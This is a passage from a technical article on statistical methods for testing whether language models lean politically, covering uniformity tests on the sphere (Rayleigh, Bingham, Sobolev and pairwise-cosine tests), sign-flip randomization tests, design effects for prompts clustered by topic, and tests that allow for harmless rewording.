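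Wording explains part of the gap. On public assistance, GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass item that people who can work but refuse to shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a survey item that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Models close to the centre were also sensitive to how the request was worded. Llama 2 7B without instruction training looked moderately left-wing when asked to "give your opinion" and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond".

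### The centre is a choice

The Political Compass website describes the test as applicable to all democracies, and its zero point isn't the average opinion of any particular public. Pew Research Center's *Political Party Quiz* (2012) centres each scale on the average registered voter in the United States. In *Only a Little to the Left*, zero means equal support for left-wing and right-wing statements, so the zero point depends on how extreme the statements are. If the right-wing statements were more radical than the left-wing ones, a moderate would appear to lean left.

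Moving the centre greatly changes the angles of the 26 models in the study by Sakhawat and colleagues. The table compares angles measured from the official centre with angles measured from the models' average position, (−3.69, −4.32).

| Model | Position | Angle from (0, 0) | Angle from the average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (−6.54, −7.79) | 230° | 231° |
| GPT-5 | (−5.39, −6.07) | 228° | 226° |
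| GPT-4o | (−2.81, −4.90) | 240° | 327° |
| Mistral Medium 3 | (−2.50, −3.40) | 234° | 38° |
| Grok 4 | (−0.44, −5.81) | 266° | 335° |
| Command R | (−1.42, 0.58) | 158° | 65° |

When angles are measured from the models' average position instead of the map's official centre, Mistral Medium 3 moves from left-libertarian to right-authoritarian with the same answers. Across all 26 models, R̄ falls from 0.96 to 0.10. A large fall was almost inevitable, because arrows drawn from the average position must sum to zero before they are scaled to unit length. The fall doesn't refute the shared lean, but it shows that the lean is relative to the official centre. A centre based on real voters or legislators would give the angles a clearer meaning, though only for that country and year.

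The difference between two models' positions doesn't depend on where the map's origin is. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 6.1 points to the left of Grok 4 and 2.0 points more libertarian.

### So are the axes

Stretching one axis also changes the angle of every arrow that isn't parallel to an axis. Doubling all the social scores would move a model at 225° to 243°. Pew Research Center compresses the ends of its scales with a logarithm to make differences between groups easier to see. This compression would change the angle of someone with extreme economic views and moderate social ones.

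A bigger problem is that an axis may not measure what its name suggests. SapplyValues scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism, so Sakhawat and colleagues could check which of the two the Political Compass's social axis follows. Across the models, the social axis had a correlation of only 0.05 with authority but −0.64 with progressivism. For these models, then, a "libertarian" position on the compass mostly reflects progressive views on culture.

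On the economic and authority axes of SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 models fall on the authoritarian side. R̄ is still high, at 0.87, but the mean direction is 159°, compared with 228° on the Political Compass. The third test, 8 Values, instead places 23 of the models on the side of liberty. The economic result is much more consistent across the tests. All 26 models are left of centre on the Political Compass, and all but Grok 4 are on the other two tests.

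## Tests of whether directions are spread uniformly

Even directions with no pattern have an R̄ above 0, so tests of uniformity calculate how large an R̄ chance could produce. Their null hypothesis is that the n directions are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on the sphere, in which every direction is equally likely. Neither independence nor uniformity is a safe assumption for a language model's answers, but the tests are easiest to understand when both hold.

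People asked whether directions are spread uniformly long before these tests existed. Reverbel (2026), in *Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere*, mentions John Michell, who argued in 1767 that the night sky has too many close pairs and groups of stars for a uniform scatter. Such clusters are one departure from uniformity, and a single preferred direction is another. A test that is very good at finding one can miss the other completely.

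### The Rayleigh test

Lord Rayleigh's test, published in 1919, uses the statistic

Rayleigh statistic = n × p × R̄²,

where p is the dimension. The squares of a unit vector's p entries add up to 1. If every direction is equally likely, each entry has an average of 0 and an average square of 1/p. The mean of n such entries then has a variance of 1/(np), and multiplying it by √(np) gives a number that roughly follows the standard normal distribution. The Rayleigh statistic is the sum of the squares of p such numbers, so it roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. That distribution has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(2p).

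Suppose a model's answers on 200 topics give 200 directions on a two-axis map, with an R̄ of 0.15. The statistic is 200 × 2 × 0.15² = 9.0, compared with an expected value of 2 if the directions were uniform. In two dimensions, the p-value is e^(−statistic/2), which here is 0.011. Uniform directions would produce an R̄ at least this large about once in 90 tries.

The five arrows in the earlier example had a much higher R̄, 0.52, but their statistic is only 2.7 and the p-value is 0.26. The chi-squared approximation is less accurate in small samples. *Frame theory in directional statistics* (2011) gives a corrected statistic whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n. For the five arrows, the correction only changes the p-value from 0.26 to 0.27.

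The formula also works in one dimension, where every answer is +1 or −1. A model that takes the liberal side on 60% of 239 statements and the conservative side on the rest has an R̄ of 0.2, which gives a statistic of 9.6 and a p-value of 0.002. In this case, the test is the same as the usual chi-squared test of whether a coin is fair.

The Rayleigh test is suited to detecting a single preferred direction. García-Portugués, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2021) describe it in *On the power of Sobolev tests for isotropy* as the likelihood ratio test within the von Mises–Fisher family, so it compares how well the uniform distribution and the best-fitting one-peaked distribution in that family fit the data.

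### A small R̄ can be highly significant

With 1,000 directions in 768 dimensions and an R̄ of 0.1, the Rayleigh statistic is 1,000 × 768 × 0.1², or 7,680. Under uniformity, its expected value is 768 and its standard deviation is 39, so the result is 176 standard deviations above the expected value, which chance can't explain. The directions still agree only slightly, since the average cosine between two of them is 0.009.

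R̄ varies little by chance in high dimensions, because fluctuations in hundreds of entries average out. For 1,000 uniform directions in 768 dimensions, R̄ is almost always very close to 0.0316, and a value of 0.0330 is significant at the 5% level. For the same number of directions on a circle, R̄ would have to reach 0.0547 to be significant at that level. The table shows cases where an R̄ of 0.1 is not significant and others where it is highly significant.

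| Directions n | Dimension p | Rayleigh statistic | Expected value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 768 | 768 | 768 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 768 | 7,680 | 768 | practically 0 |

A p-value shows how hard a result is to explain by chance, not how strongly the directions agree. Studies should therefore report the p-value separately from a measure of strength, such as the average pairwise cosine, and give the number of directions n and their dimension p with both.

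The chi-squared approximation assumes that n is large and p is fixed, which is doubtful for 100 answers in 768 dimensions. *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* (Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2015) uses a version for high dimensions, which subtracts p from the Rayleigh statistic, divides by √(2p) and compares the result with the standard normal distribution. This works whenever n and p are both large, whichever is larger. The standardized statistic equals (n − 1) × √(p/2) × the average pairwise cosine, so the test uses the same average that corrects R̄ for its upward bias.

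Cutting and colleagues also prove that no other test that treats all directions alike is more powerful against weak von Mises–Fisher alternatives. Their results imply that, with 200 topics, the test has an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level when the population's average vector has a length of about 0.16 on a circle, but only 0.025 in 768 dimensions. The figure for 768 dimensions assumes that the directions would otherwise be uniform, but any other unevenness in the embeddings could also produce a significant result.

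### Testing a direction chosen in advance

The Rayleigh test in effect searches every direction, because R̄ is the average cosine between the data points and the direction that fits them best. A researcher who already has a left–right axis doesn't need this search.

Cutting and colleagues show that the best test for a known direction, given by a unit vector a along that axis, is to multiply the average cosine between the observed directions and a by √(np) and compare the result with the standard normal distribution. If the 200 directions with an R̄ of 0.15 have a mean direction exactly along a, the result is 3.0 and the one-sided p-value is 0.0013, while the Rayleigh test gives 0.011. If their mean direction is perpendicular to a, the result is 0. The sign shows which way along the axis the answers lean on average.

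The advantage grows with dimension. With 200 topics in 768 dimensions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an average cosine of about 0.006 with the known axis, while the Rayleigh test needs an average cosine of 0.025 for the same chance. But the axis has to come from other data, such as labelled texts. If a researcher used the mean direction of the answers themselves as a, even uniform directions in 768 dimensions would score about 28 instead of about 0.

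### Two opposite ends

Suppose 100 of a model's 200 directions point to 0° and the other 100 to 180°. Every direction u has a partner −u that cancels it, so R̄ and the Rayleigh statistic are both zero. They would also be zero if the directions at each end were spread over 60°, as long as every direction still had an opposite partner. Tighter clusters or more topics would not help the Rayleigh test detect this pattern, because the two ends would still cancel.

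If a fair coin toss decides which end each topic falls on, one end usually gets a few more topics by chance. A Rayleigh test at the 5% level then rejects uniformity about 8% of the time on a circle and 30% of the time in 768 dimensions, however many topics there are. In *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres*, Jiang and Pham (2025) find a similar limit when directions are spread evenly over only some of the dimensions, where the test's power never exceeds one half. So in high dimensions, a significant Rayleigh result doesn't prove that the model prefers one end.

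Averaging products of entries, instead of the entries themselves, keeps opposite directions from cancelling. The outer product of a direction u with itself is a p × p table with the product of u's i-th and j-th entries in row i and column j. Averaging these tables over all n directions gives a matrix S. Replacing u with −u changes the sign of both factors in each product, which leaves the product the same, so opposite directions reinforce each other in S.

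S can also be used to measure how closely the data line up with any axis. For a unit vector b, bᵀSb is the average squared cosine of the angle between b and the data vectors. If the directions are uniform, this average should be close to 1/p for every b, so S should be close to I/p, the matrix with 1/p along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

The Bingham test, from 1974, measures the difference:

Bingham statistic = n × p(p + 2)/2 × (sum of the squared entries of S − I/p).

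The test compares its statistic to a chi-squared distribution with (p − 1)(p + 2)/2 degrees of freedom. The symmetric p × p matrix S has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries, but its diagonal always sums to 1, which removes one degree of freedom.

In the example with 100 directions at each end, S has 1 in its top left corner and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting I/2 leaves ½ and −½ on the diagonal, and their squares sum to ½. The Bingham statistic is 200 × 4 × ½, or 400, compared with an expected value of 2. Kulkarni's six orientations, which cancelled when treated as arrows, have a statistic of about 12 and a p-value of about 0.003. On a circle, the Bingham test is the same as a Rayleigh test on doubled angles, since 0° and 180° become 0° and 360°, which are the same direction.

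The Bingham test has zero degrees of freedom in one dimension, because +1 and −1 have the same square. If a study records only which side each answer takes, every answer is either +1 or −1, and no test of these directions can show whether answers that cancel out are strong or weak.

Balanced patterns are also harder to detect. Suppose each answer has a component of fixed size along some axis and is otherwise random. With 200 topics in 768 dimensions, the Rayleigh test has an 80% chance of detecting a component of about 0.025 if it points the same way on every topic. If the component points one way on half the topics and the opposite way on the rest, it must be about 0.076 for the Bingham test to have the same chance.

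### Reading the two tests together

A strong single peak can make the Bingham test significant, because it raises the average squared cosine along its axis. A significant result therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has two opposed groups of answers. For 1,000 directions drawn from a von Mises–Fisher distribution in 768 dimensions whose average vector has length 0.1, the Rayleigh statistic will be about 196 standard deviations above its expected value under uniformity, and the Bingham statistic about 38. Two balanced, opposed groups instead produce a high Bingham statistic and an unremarkable Rayleigh statistic.

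The Bingham test is much worse than the Rayleigh test at detecting a weak single peak. Jiang and Pham report that it needs a concentration κ proportional to p^(3/4)/n^(1/4), while the Rayleigh test needs one proportional to p^(3/4)/n^(1/2). Leaving constants aside, the Bingham test therefore needs a κ nearly four times as high with n = 200 topics. On a circle, the expected Bingham statistic is 2 for uniform directions and only about 2.05 for 200 directions from a von Mises–Fisher distribution whose average vector has length 0.15.

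The standard model for directions that cluster at two opposite ends is the Watson distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(κ(μ·x)²). The square gives it equal peaks at μ and −μ when κ is positive. Pham (2026), in *Exact detection threshold of the packing test*, summarizes the high-dimensional results: the Rayleigh test is optimal against von Mises–Fisher distributions but has no useful power against Watson distributions, whereas the Bingham test is optimal against Watson distributions but suboptimal against von Mises–Fisher ones.

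The Rayleigh and Bingham tests can both miss the same departure from uniformity. *Frame theory in directional statistics* points out that S can equal I/p even when the directions are far from uniform. For example, 300 directions divided equally among 0°, 120° and 240° average to zero and have an S of exactly I/2, so their Rayleigh and Bingham statistics are both 0. The same is true of answers divided equally among left, right, up and down on a political map.

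### The Sobolev family

A more general way to detect clusters on a circle is to multiply every angle by a whole number k and compute the mean resultant length of the new angles, R̄ₖ. The Rayleigh test uses k = 1 and the Bingham test uses k = 2, and higher values can detect patterns that both tests miss. Three equally spaced clusters show up at k = 3, because 0°, 120° and 240° all become multiples of 360°, and four show up at k = 4.

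Sobolev tests, which Rudolf Beran and Evarist Giné developed between 1968 and 1975, use a weighted sum of 2n × R̄ₖ² over k, where n is the number of directions and R̄ₖ is their mean resultant length after each angle is multiplied by k. In higher dimensions, polynomials in the cosine between two directions replace the multiplied angles. A Sobolev test that gives weight to every k will detect any fixed departure from uniformity, given enough data, but a test that gives weight to only finitely many values of k will miss some patterns.

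Two older tests for the circle do something similar by counting directions. At each point around the circle, they compare the share of directions passed since a chosen starting point with the share expected under uniformity. The Kuiper test adds the largest excess to the largest shortfall, so the result doesn't depend on the starting point. The Watson test, which has the same author as the Watson distribution but is otherwise unrelated to it, subtracts the average gap from each gap and then averages the squares. Borodavka and Ebner (2023), in *A general maximal projection approach to uniformity testing on the hypersphere*, classify the two tests as circular versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests, respectively.

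The Watson test is a Sobolev test with weights proportional to 1/k², so it gives some weight to every pattern. For 300 directions in three equal, tight clusters 120° apart, its statistic is about 2.8, far above the 5% threshold of 0.187. Neither test works above two dimensions without modification, but *On a projection-based class of uniformity tests on the hypersphere* extends the Watson test to spheres of any dimension.

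Some newer tests let the user adjust the weights. Axmann, Ebner and García-Portugués (2026) propose a Sobolev test with a tuning parameter λ in *On Stein's test of uniformity on the hypersphere*. In their formula for the circle, the k = 2 term has about a quarter of the weight of the k = 1 term when λ is 0.5, and about eight times its weight when λ is 5. They suggest choosing λ to maximize the test's power against a particular alternative. A researcher looking for a single preferred direction would therefore choose a small λ before seeing the results.

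Machine learning researchers also use these tests to spread directions out when training models. *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021) draws on them to spread out the directions of a neural network's weights. *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) trains models to spread their embeddings evenly and finds that some tests favour local clusters, while others push all the points apart.

### Odd, even and parity blindness

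Opposite directions differ by 180°. Multiplying both angles by k makes the difference 180° × k, so the resulting arrows point in opposite directions if k is odd and in the same direction if k is even. Directions split evenly between opposite ends therefore cancel at every odd k, and a test that uses only odd values of k will miss them, however many it uses. García-Portugués and colleagues prove a version of this for weak patterns in any dimension. They also prove the reverse case, that a test using only even values of k misses patterns that appear only at odd k.

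The problem also affects Peter Jupp's 2008 data-driven Sobolev test, which is designed to choose k from the data. It adds the terms for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops where the total minus a penalty of log n per degree of freedom is largest. With enough data the test finds any fixed pattern, but Reverbel shows that it can miss weak patterns with balanced ends. When the pattern weakens at a matching rate as the sample grows, the test almost always stops at k = 1, where it is the Rayleigh test.

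In three dimensions, the k = 2 term has five degrees of freedom, so it must exceed 5 log n to be worth adding to the k = 1 term. That threshold is 26 for 200 directions and 37 for 1,500. In a Bingham test, a value of 11 is significant at the 5% level. A value of 20 would normally be left out, even though its p-value is about 0.001.

Reverbel's solution is to always include k = 2 in the test. He compared the two versions on 5,000 simulated samples per setting in three dimensions, each with 200, 500 or 1,500 directions. Against weak Watson patterns, the original version rejected uniformity less often as the samples grew. The adapted version kept useful power, though less than the Bingham test. Against weak von Mises–Fisher patterns, the adapted version did worse than the original.

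That loss of power could be severe for embeddings. In 768 dimensions the k = 1 term has 768 degrees of freedom and the k = 2 term has 295,295, so random variation in the k = 2 term can easily hide a weak lean. If 1,000 directions come from a von Mises–Fisher distribution whose average vector has length 0.02, the Rayleigh statistic will average about 8 standard deviations above the value expected under uniformity, but the sum of the two terms will average less than half a standard deviation above its expected value. Pham cites a proof that a weighted sum of the standardized Rayleigh and Bingham statistics can match the Rayleigh test's detection rate against von Mises–Fisher patterns only if the Bingham weight is zero. It seems better to run the two tests separately, each at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%.

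### Using all the pairwise cosines

The Rayleigh test uses the average of the pairwise cosines, and the Bingham test uses the average of their squares. The packing test of 2013 uses only the largest squared cosine. It can therefore find a few directions that are almost identical or almost opposite, such as near-duplicate answers, but it is poor at detecting a weak tendency shared by all directions. Pham proves that the κ this test requires to detect a von Mises–Fisher pattern is proportional to p^(3/4)/(log n)^(1/4). Ignoring constants, this is about 20 times what the Rayleigh test requires with 1,000 directions, and collecting more data barely lowers it.

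Jiang and Pham use the whole distribution of pairwise cosines. They prove that any departure from uniformity changes the distribution of the cosine between two independent draws. For every value t, their test compares the share of pairs with a cosine of at most t with the share expected under uniformity, and takes the largest difference.

When n and p are both large, the 5% threshold for this difference is 1.36/√(n(n − 1)/2). With 1,000 directions, there are 499,500 pairs and the threshold is 0.19 percentage points. The weak lean of length 0.02 would lower the share of pairs with a negative cosine from 50% to about 49.6%, which is a large enough change to detect. In low dimensions, the threshold has to come from simulation.

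The way the distribution changes also gives a clue to the pattern. In Jiang and Pham's calculations, a von Mises–Fisher pattern shifts the cosines upward, so fewer pairs fall below any given value. A Watson pattern spreads them out, so more are strongly negative or strongly positive. Their test doesn't use this information because it keeps only the size of the largest difference, but a plot of the cosines would show it.

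They compared their test with the Rayleigh, Bingham and packing tests in simulations of three patterns: von Mises–Fisher, Watson, and directions confined to some of the dimensions. The Watson simulations used 400 directions in 600 dimensions, and the other two used 80 directions in 80 dimensions. Only their test had strong power against all three patterns. The Rayleigh test had slightly more power against the von Mises–Fisher pattern but missed the other two. The Bingham test had slightly more power than theirs against confined directions but missed the von Mises–Fisher pattern when it was weak.

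The Bingham test is very sensitive to unused dimensions. Jiang and Pham's formula gives it about an 80% chance of detecting that 200 directions use only 749 of 768 dimensions. A significant Bingham result on embeddings may therefore reflect unused dimensions rather than opposed answers.

They also construct a pattern that all three older tests fail to detect. It has p + 1 small, equally spaced clusters, like arrows at 0°, 120° and 240° in two dimensions. When p is much larger than n², almost every direction in the sample comes from a different cluster, and almost every pair has a cosine very close to −1/p. These directions are too close to perpendicular to be uniform. Cosines between uniform directions would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√p, and the new test detects that this scatter is missing.

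The test is less useful for establishing a lean because it detects so many patterns. A significant result could come from clusters by subject or unused dimensions, as well as from a preferred direction. The Rayleigh test, or the test along a known axis, more directly tests whether a model leans one way. The Bingham test and Jiang and Pham's test can then check for patterns that an average would hide.

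| Pattern of directions | Test that finds it | Test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| One preferred direction, weak | Rayleigh; more powerful still, a test along the correct axis if known in advance | Bingham, packing |
| Two opposite ends, evenly balanced | Bingham | Rayleigh |
| Two opposite ends, evenly balanced and weak | Bingham, Reverbel's adapted test | Rayleigh, Jupp's data-driven test |
| Three equal clusters 120° apart on a circle | Kuiper, Watson | Rayleigh, Bingham |
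| Uniform, but with a few dimensions unused | Bingham, Jiang and Pham's test | Rayleigh |
| A few nearly identical or opposite directions among many scattered ones | Packing, Jiang and Pham's test | Rayleigh, Bingham |
| p + 1 equally spaced clusters in very high dimension | Jiang and Pham's test | Rayleigh, Bingham, packing |

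## What "no lean" should mean as a hypothesis to test

A significant Rayleigh or Bingham result shows that a model's directions are not uniform. To conclude that the model leans, we must also assume that a model without a lean would spread its answers evenly over every direction and that only a lean could make them uneven, but both assumptions are usually false.

Answers to the Political Compass can point in only four directions, so they can't spread over every direction. The Bingham test of uniformity ignores which end of an axis an answer takes, so its statistic for the 61 scored items is 20.5 for every possible set of answers, with a p-value of about 0.00004. The test therefore rejects uniformity for every model, including one that answers each item by coin toss.

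The Rayleigh test has the same problem when the available answers lie on one side of the sphere. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0° and 90°. A model that picks among them at random will have an R̄ of about 0.9, and with 20 topics the p-value is about one in ten million. Real embeddings can be this lopsided. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) embedded answers from 23 models and from human volunteers to the same 390 prompts. The average cosine between two people's answers to the same prompt was 0.66, where uniform directions would give 0. People answering the same prompt write about the same subject, so the test would reject uniformity for their answers whatever their opinions.

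Habits unrelated to content can also make directions uneven. A model that answers "strongly disagree" to every Political Compass item has an R̄ of 0.31 and a Rayleigh p-value of 0.003, because the social items are unbalanced. Such habits are common. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same option slot up to 92% of the time. Changing the null hypothesis won't remove such a habit, so the questionnaire needs balanced items and options in varied order.

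A more realistic null can come from the study's design. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) keeps the pairwise comparisons that the models faced but decides them with 25,000 random rankings instead. This shows how often items with a given feature would win if the models' preferences were unrelated to that feature. Random answers to a political questionnaire would similarly show what R̄ to expect from a model that ignores the content.

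### Three null hypotheses

"No lean" could mean any of three things.

| Null hypothesis | Meaning | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every direction is equally likely | Some pattern, possibly created by the questionnaire |
| Symmetric | Every direction is as likely as its opposite | One side of the centre outweighs the other |
| Reference-based | The model's answers don't differ systematically from those of a named group or model | A consistent difference from that reference |

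All uniform distributions are symmetric, but not all symmetric distributions are uniform. For example, coin-toss answers to the Political Compass are symmetric but use only four directions. Symmetry rules out a lean, but a model can satisfy the symmetric null and still express strong opinions. It could take a strong left-wing stance on some topics and an equally strong right-wing stance on others, as long as each topic is equally likely to get either stance.

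The symmetric null makes sense only if the opposite of a direction means something. It does on a political map, where the opposite of left is right, but reversing the embedding of an answer in favour of higher taxes doesn't generally produce the embedding of an answer against them. We can avoid this problem by using a difference vector for each topic, which is the embedding of the model's answer minus the embedding of the reference's answer. If the two answers are interchangeable, swapping them reverses the difference vector without changing any probabilities. The difference vectors are then symmetric about zero, however uneven the embedding space is, so a test of symmetry can also test the reference-based null.

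### From sign tests to sign flips

The ordinary sign test counts how many numbers are positive and how many are negative, ignoring their size. Paindaveine and Verdebout (2016), in *On high-dimensional sign tests*, describe a version for vectors, where a vector's "sign" is the unit vector in the same direction. The Rayleigh statistic of these signs tests whether the data are centred on zero. Distances from the centre can follow any pattern, but the usual threshold still requires directions around the centre to be uniform. Paindaveine and Verdebout suggest that rescaling the coordinates may bring the data closer to this condition, but don't study how well it works.

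*Note on High Dimensional Spatial-Sign Test for One Sample Problem* (Zhao and Feng, 2026) examines what happens without uniformity. For a fixed dimension p and a large sample, nR̄² then behaves like a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. The weights are the population's average squared cosines with each of its principal axes. They all equal 1/p under uniformity, but in uneven data one axis can have most of the total weight. This is why the Rayleigh test rejects too often when each direction is one of two opposites picked by a fair coin flip. Zhao and Feng report that a normal approximation often rejects too frequently in uneven data, and that a chi-square approximation designed to correct this rejects too rarely.

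They solve this by centring the data and then reversing vectors at random, which reproduces the uneven spread without modelling it. In simulations with 40 to 120 observations in 100 to 400 dimensions, this kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

When the null already fixes the centre at zero, there is no need to estimate it. The test then works as follows:

1. Average the difference vectors within each topic, so that each topic supplies one vector.
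2. Compute R̄ from the topic vectors.
3. Toss a coin for each topic, reverse its vector if the coin lands heads, and recompute R̄.
4. Repeat for every combination of flips, or a large random sample of them. The p-value is the share of combinations, including the original one, whose R̄ is at least as large as the observed value.

Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) show in *Randomization Inference* that this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, at any sample size, if the vectors are independent and each has the same distribution as its reverse. The same procedure works with the average of the unscaled topic vectors, which preserves the size of each difference.

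The five arrows from the earlier example all lie within 40° of a line at 20°. Of the 32 combinations of flips, 12 give an R̄ of at least 0.52, so the p-value is 0.38, compared with 0.26 from the Rayleigh test. The flips give a higher p-value because directions this close to a single line produce a large R̄ by chance more often than uniform directions do.

Ten topics give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Reversing every vector leaves R̄ unchanged, so at least two combinations always match the observed value, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five topics, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. Twenty topics give more than a million combinations, and a random sample of them is enough.

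If each topic counts only as left or right, the procedure is the ordinary sign test. A model that takes the same side on eight of ten topics gets a p-value of 0.11, and one that does so on nine gets 0.02. A non-significant result from ten topics is poor evidence of no lean, because the test can easily miss a real one. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of taking the left-wing side on each topic, which is similar to the consistency of Gemma 3 27B on the Political Compass. The test would detect its lean about 15% of the time with ten topics and 78% of the time with 50.

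### Symmetry is stricter than a zero average

The average difference can be zero even when the differences aren't symmetric. Suppose that, on each of ten topics, a model has a 90% chance of being one unit to the left of the reference and a 10% chance of being nine units to the right. The expected difference is zero, but the model is to the left on all ten topics 35% of the time, and the sign-flip test then gives a p-value of 0.002. A researcher who treats that result as evidence that the average isn't zero will be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

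Dutz and Zhang (2025), in *Limitations of Randomization Tests in Finite Samples*, prove that in general no test that works by rearranging or transforming the data, whether by sign flips or another method, can guarantee the correct false-alarm rate for the hypothesis of a zero average. An exception is when the only possible values are −L, 0 and L, as with answers coded left, neutral or right on a single axis, because a zero average is then the same as symmetry. In other cases the guarantee covers only symmetry, although Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that such tests are often approximately valid in large samples.

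### Prompts that share a topic

A study might use 1,000 prompts but draw them from only 20 topics. Suppose the model has no lean, but two prompts on the same topic have an average cosine of ρ because the model treats them similarly. If every topic has m prompts, each direction has m − 1 others that tend to agree with it. The expected R̄² is then not 1/n but

[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/n.

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

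With 50 prompts per topic and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. If they give an R̄ of 0.08 on a two-axis map, treating all 1,000 as independent produces a Rayleigh statistic of 12.8 and a p-value of about 0.002. With the effective sample of 64, the statistic is 0.8 and the p-value is about 0.66. The R̄ expected by chance at that sample size is about 0.125, so the observed value is smaller than usual for a model with no lean.

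More prompts on the same topics barely help, because the effective sample can't exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many prompts there are. Doubling the number of topics, with 50 prompts on each, would double the current effective sample to 127.

Measured correlations between answers to the same prompt, or to questions from the same rule, vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name, uses 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers gave an effective sample of 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on maintenance questions generated from rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, which left an effective sample of about 130 and raised the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. None of the four closest comparisons between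 top models was significant once each rule counted as one observation.

The correction depends on what the study compares. *Who Gets Named* notes that when every model answers every prompt, comparing models within each prompt increases precision, so a design effect would correct in the wrong direction. A test on difference vectors should therefore estimate ρ from the differences, not from the original answers. Subtracting the reference removes topic effects that the model and the reference share, but the model may still differ from the reference in a similar way across prompts on the same topic.

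Inserting the effective sample size into a formula for independent data is only an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes. Flipping the signs of all the prompts on a topic together avoids the need to estimate ρ. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe this approach for data with few clusters. It requires the clusters to be independent and each cluster's estimate to be roughly normal. Standard errors that adjust for clustering usually need about 50 clusters, according to the work that Didenko and colleagues review. With 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time.

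Topics may not be independent either. A model's answers on taxes and welfare could be correlated, in which case the two topics should form one cluster. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) tests for this by checking whether small groups within a larger one fall on the same side more often than they would under random flips. But merging 20 topics into five would make a significant result impossible.

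Davey and colleagues used both sign flips and clusters, but they measured how varied the answers were, not which way they leaned. For each prompt, they subtracted the average cosine between human answers from the average cosine between one model's repeated answers, then tested the differences with 20,000 random sign flips. The average difference was 0.200, so a single model's answers were more alike than those of different people. The 95% interval was 0.186 to 0.214 when they resampled prompts, and 0.169 to 0.228 when they resampled whole languages first. Allowing for similarity within a language roughly doubled the interval's width, but it still excluded zero.

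### Allowing for harmless rewording

Even the periods in a person's initials can change a model's answers. In *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025), Acharyya, Priebe and Helm asked Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The answer was yes 87.0% of the time with "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time with "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 answers to each version, the p-value was practically zero, so the difference is real, but few people would care about it.

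They therefore put harmless rewordings into the null hypothesis. The user lists prompts that should count as equivalent. In the Fisher example, these varied his title, the form of his name, the verb, and "statistician" or "biostatistician". The test samples some of these prompts, estimates the rate of yes answers to each, and finds the one whose rate is closest to the new prompt's. It rejects the null hypothesis only if the gap between those two rates exceeds a threshold, which depends on the number of prompts and answers. One run used 26 rewordings with 192,307 answers each and a threshold of 8.5 percentage points.

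The new test greatly reduced rejections for the change from "RA" to "R.A.". It still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and it could detect a change to "geneticist" with enough answers. The experiment needed about 24 million answers, which took 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200. The mathematical guarantee assumes the rewordings' yes-rates are spread evenly over a range, but the measured rates were not. The result also depends on the list of rewordings, since a broader list makes a real difference harder to detect.

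Rewording can affect embedding measures too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 13 models gave modestly more varied answers when asked for a metaphor "involving" time than when asked for one "about" time. A claim about lean should therefore hold across several wordings of each topic, for both the model and the reference.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a test for free-text answers. The test samples equal numbers of answers to an original prompt and a changed one, and embeds them. It then compares the cosines between pairs of original answers with the cosines between original and changed answers. The effect size measures how far these two sets of cosines differ. To get a p-value, the test shuffles the answers between the two prompts and recomputes the effect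 size. It shuffles answers rather than cosines because cosines that share an answer are not independent.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. Four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, should have made little difference, and four others, such as comedian and child, should have made more. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no significant change for any medical role. For the other roles, GPT-4 changed significantly on two and GPT-3.5 on three. Gemma 2 9B changed on three medical roles and none of the others. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B followed the expected pattern as closely as GPT-3.5 did.

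They also kept the prompt fixed and compared other models with GPT-4. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed from it significantly. They caution that a non-significant result means only that the test found no change in the chosen measure of similarity, not that the models answer identically.

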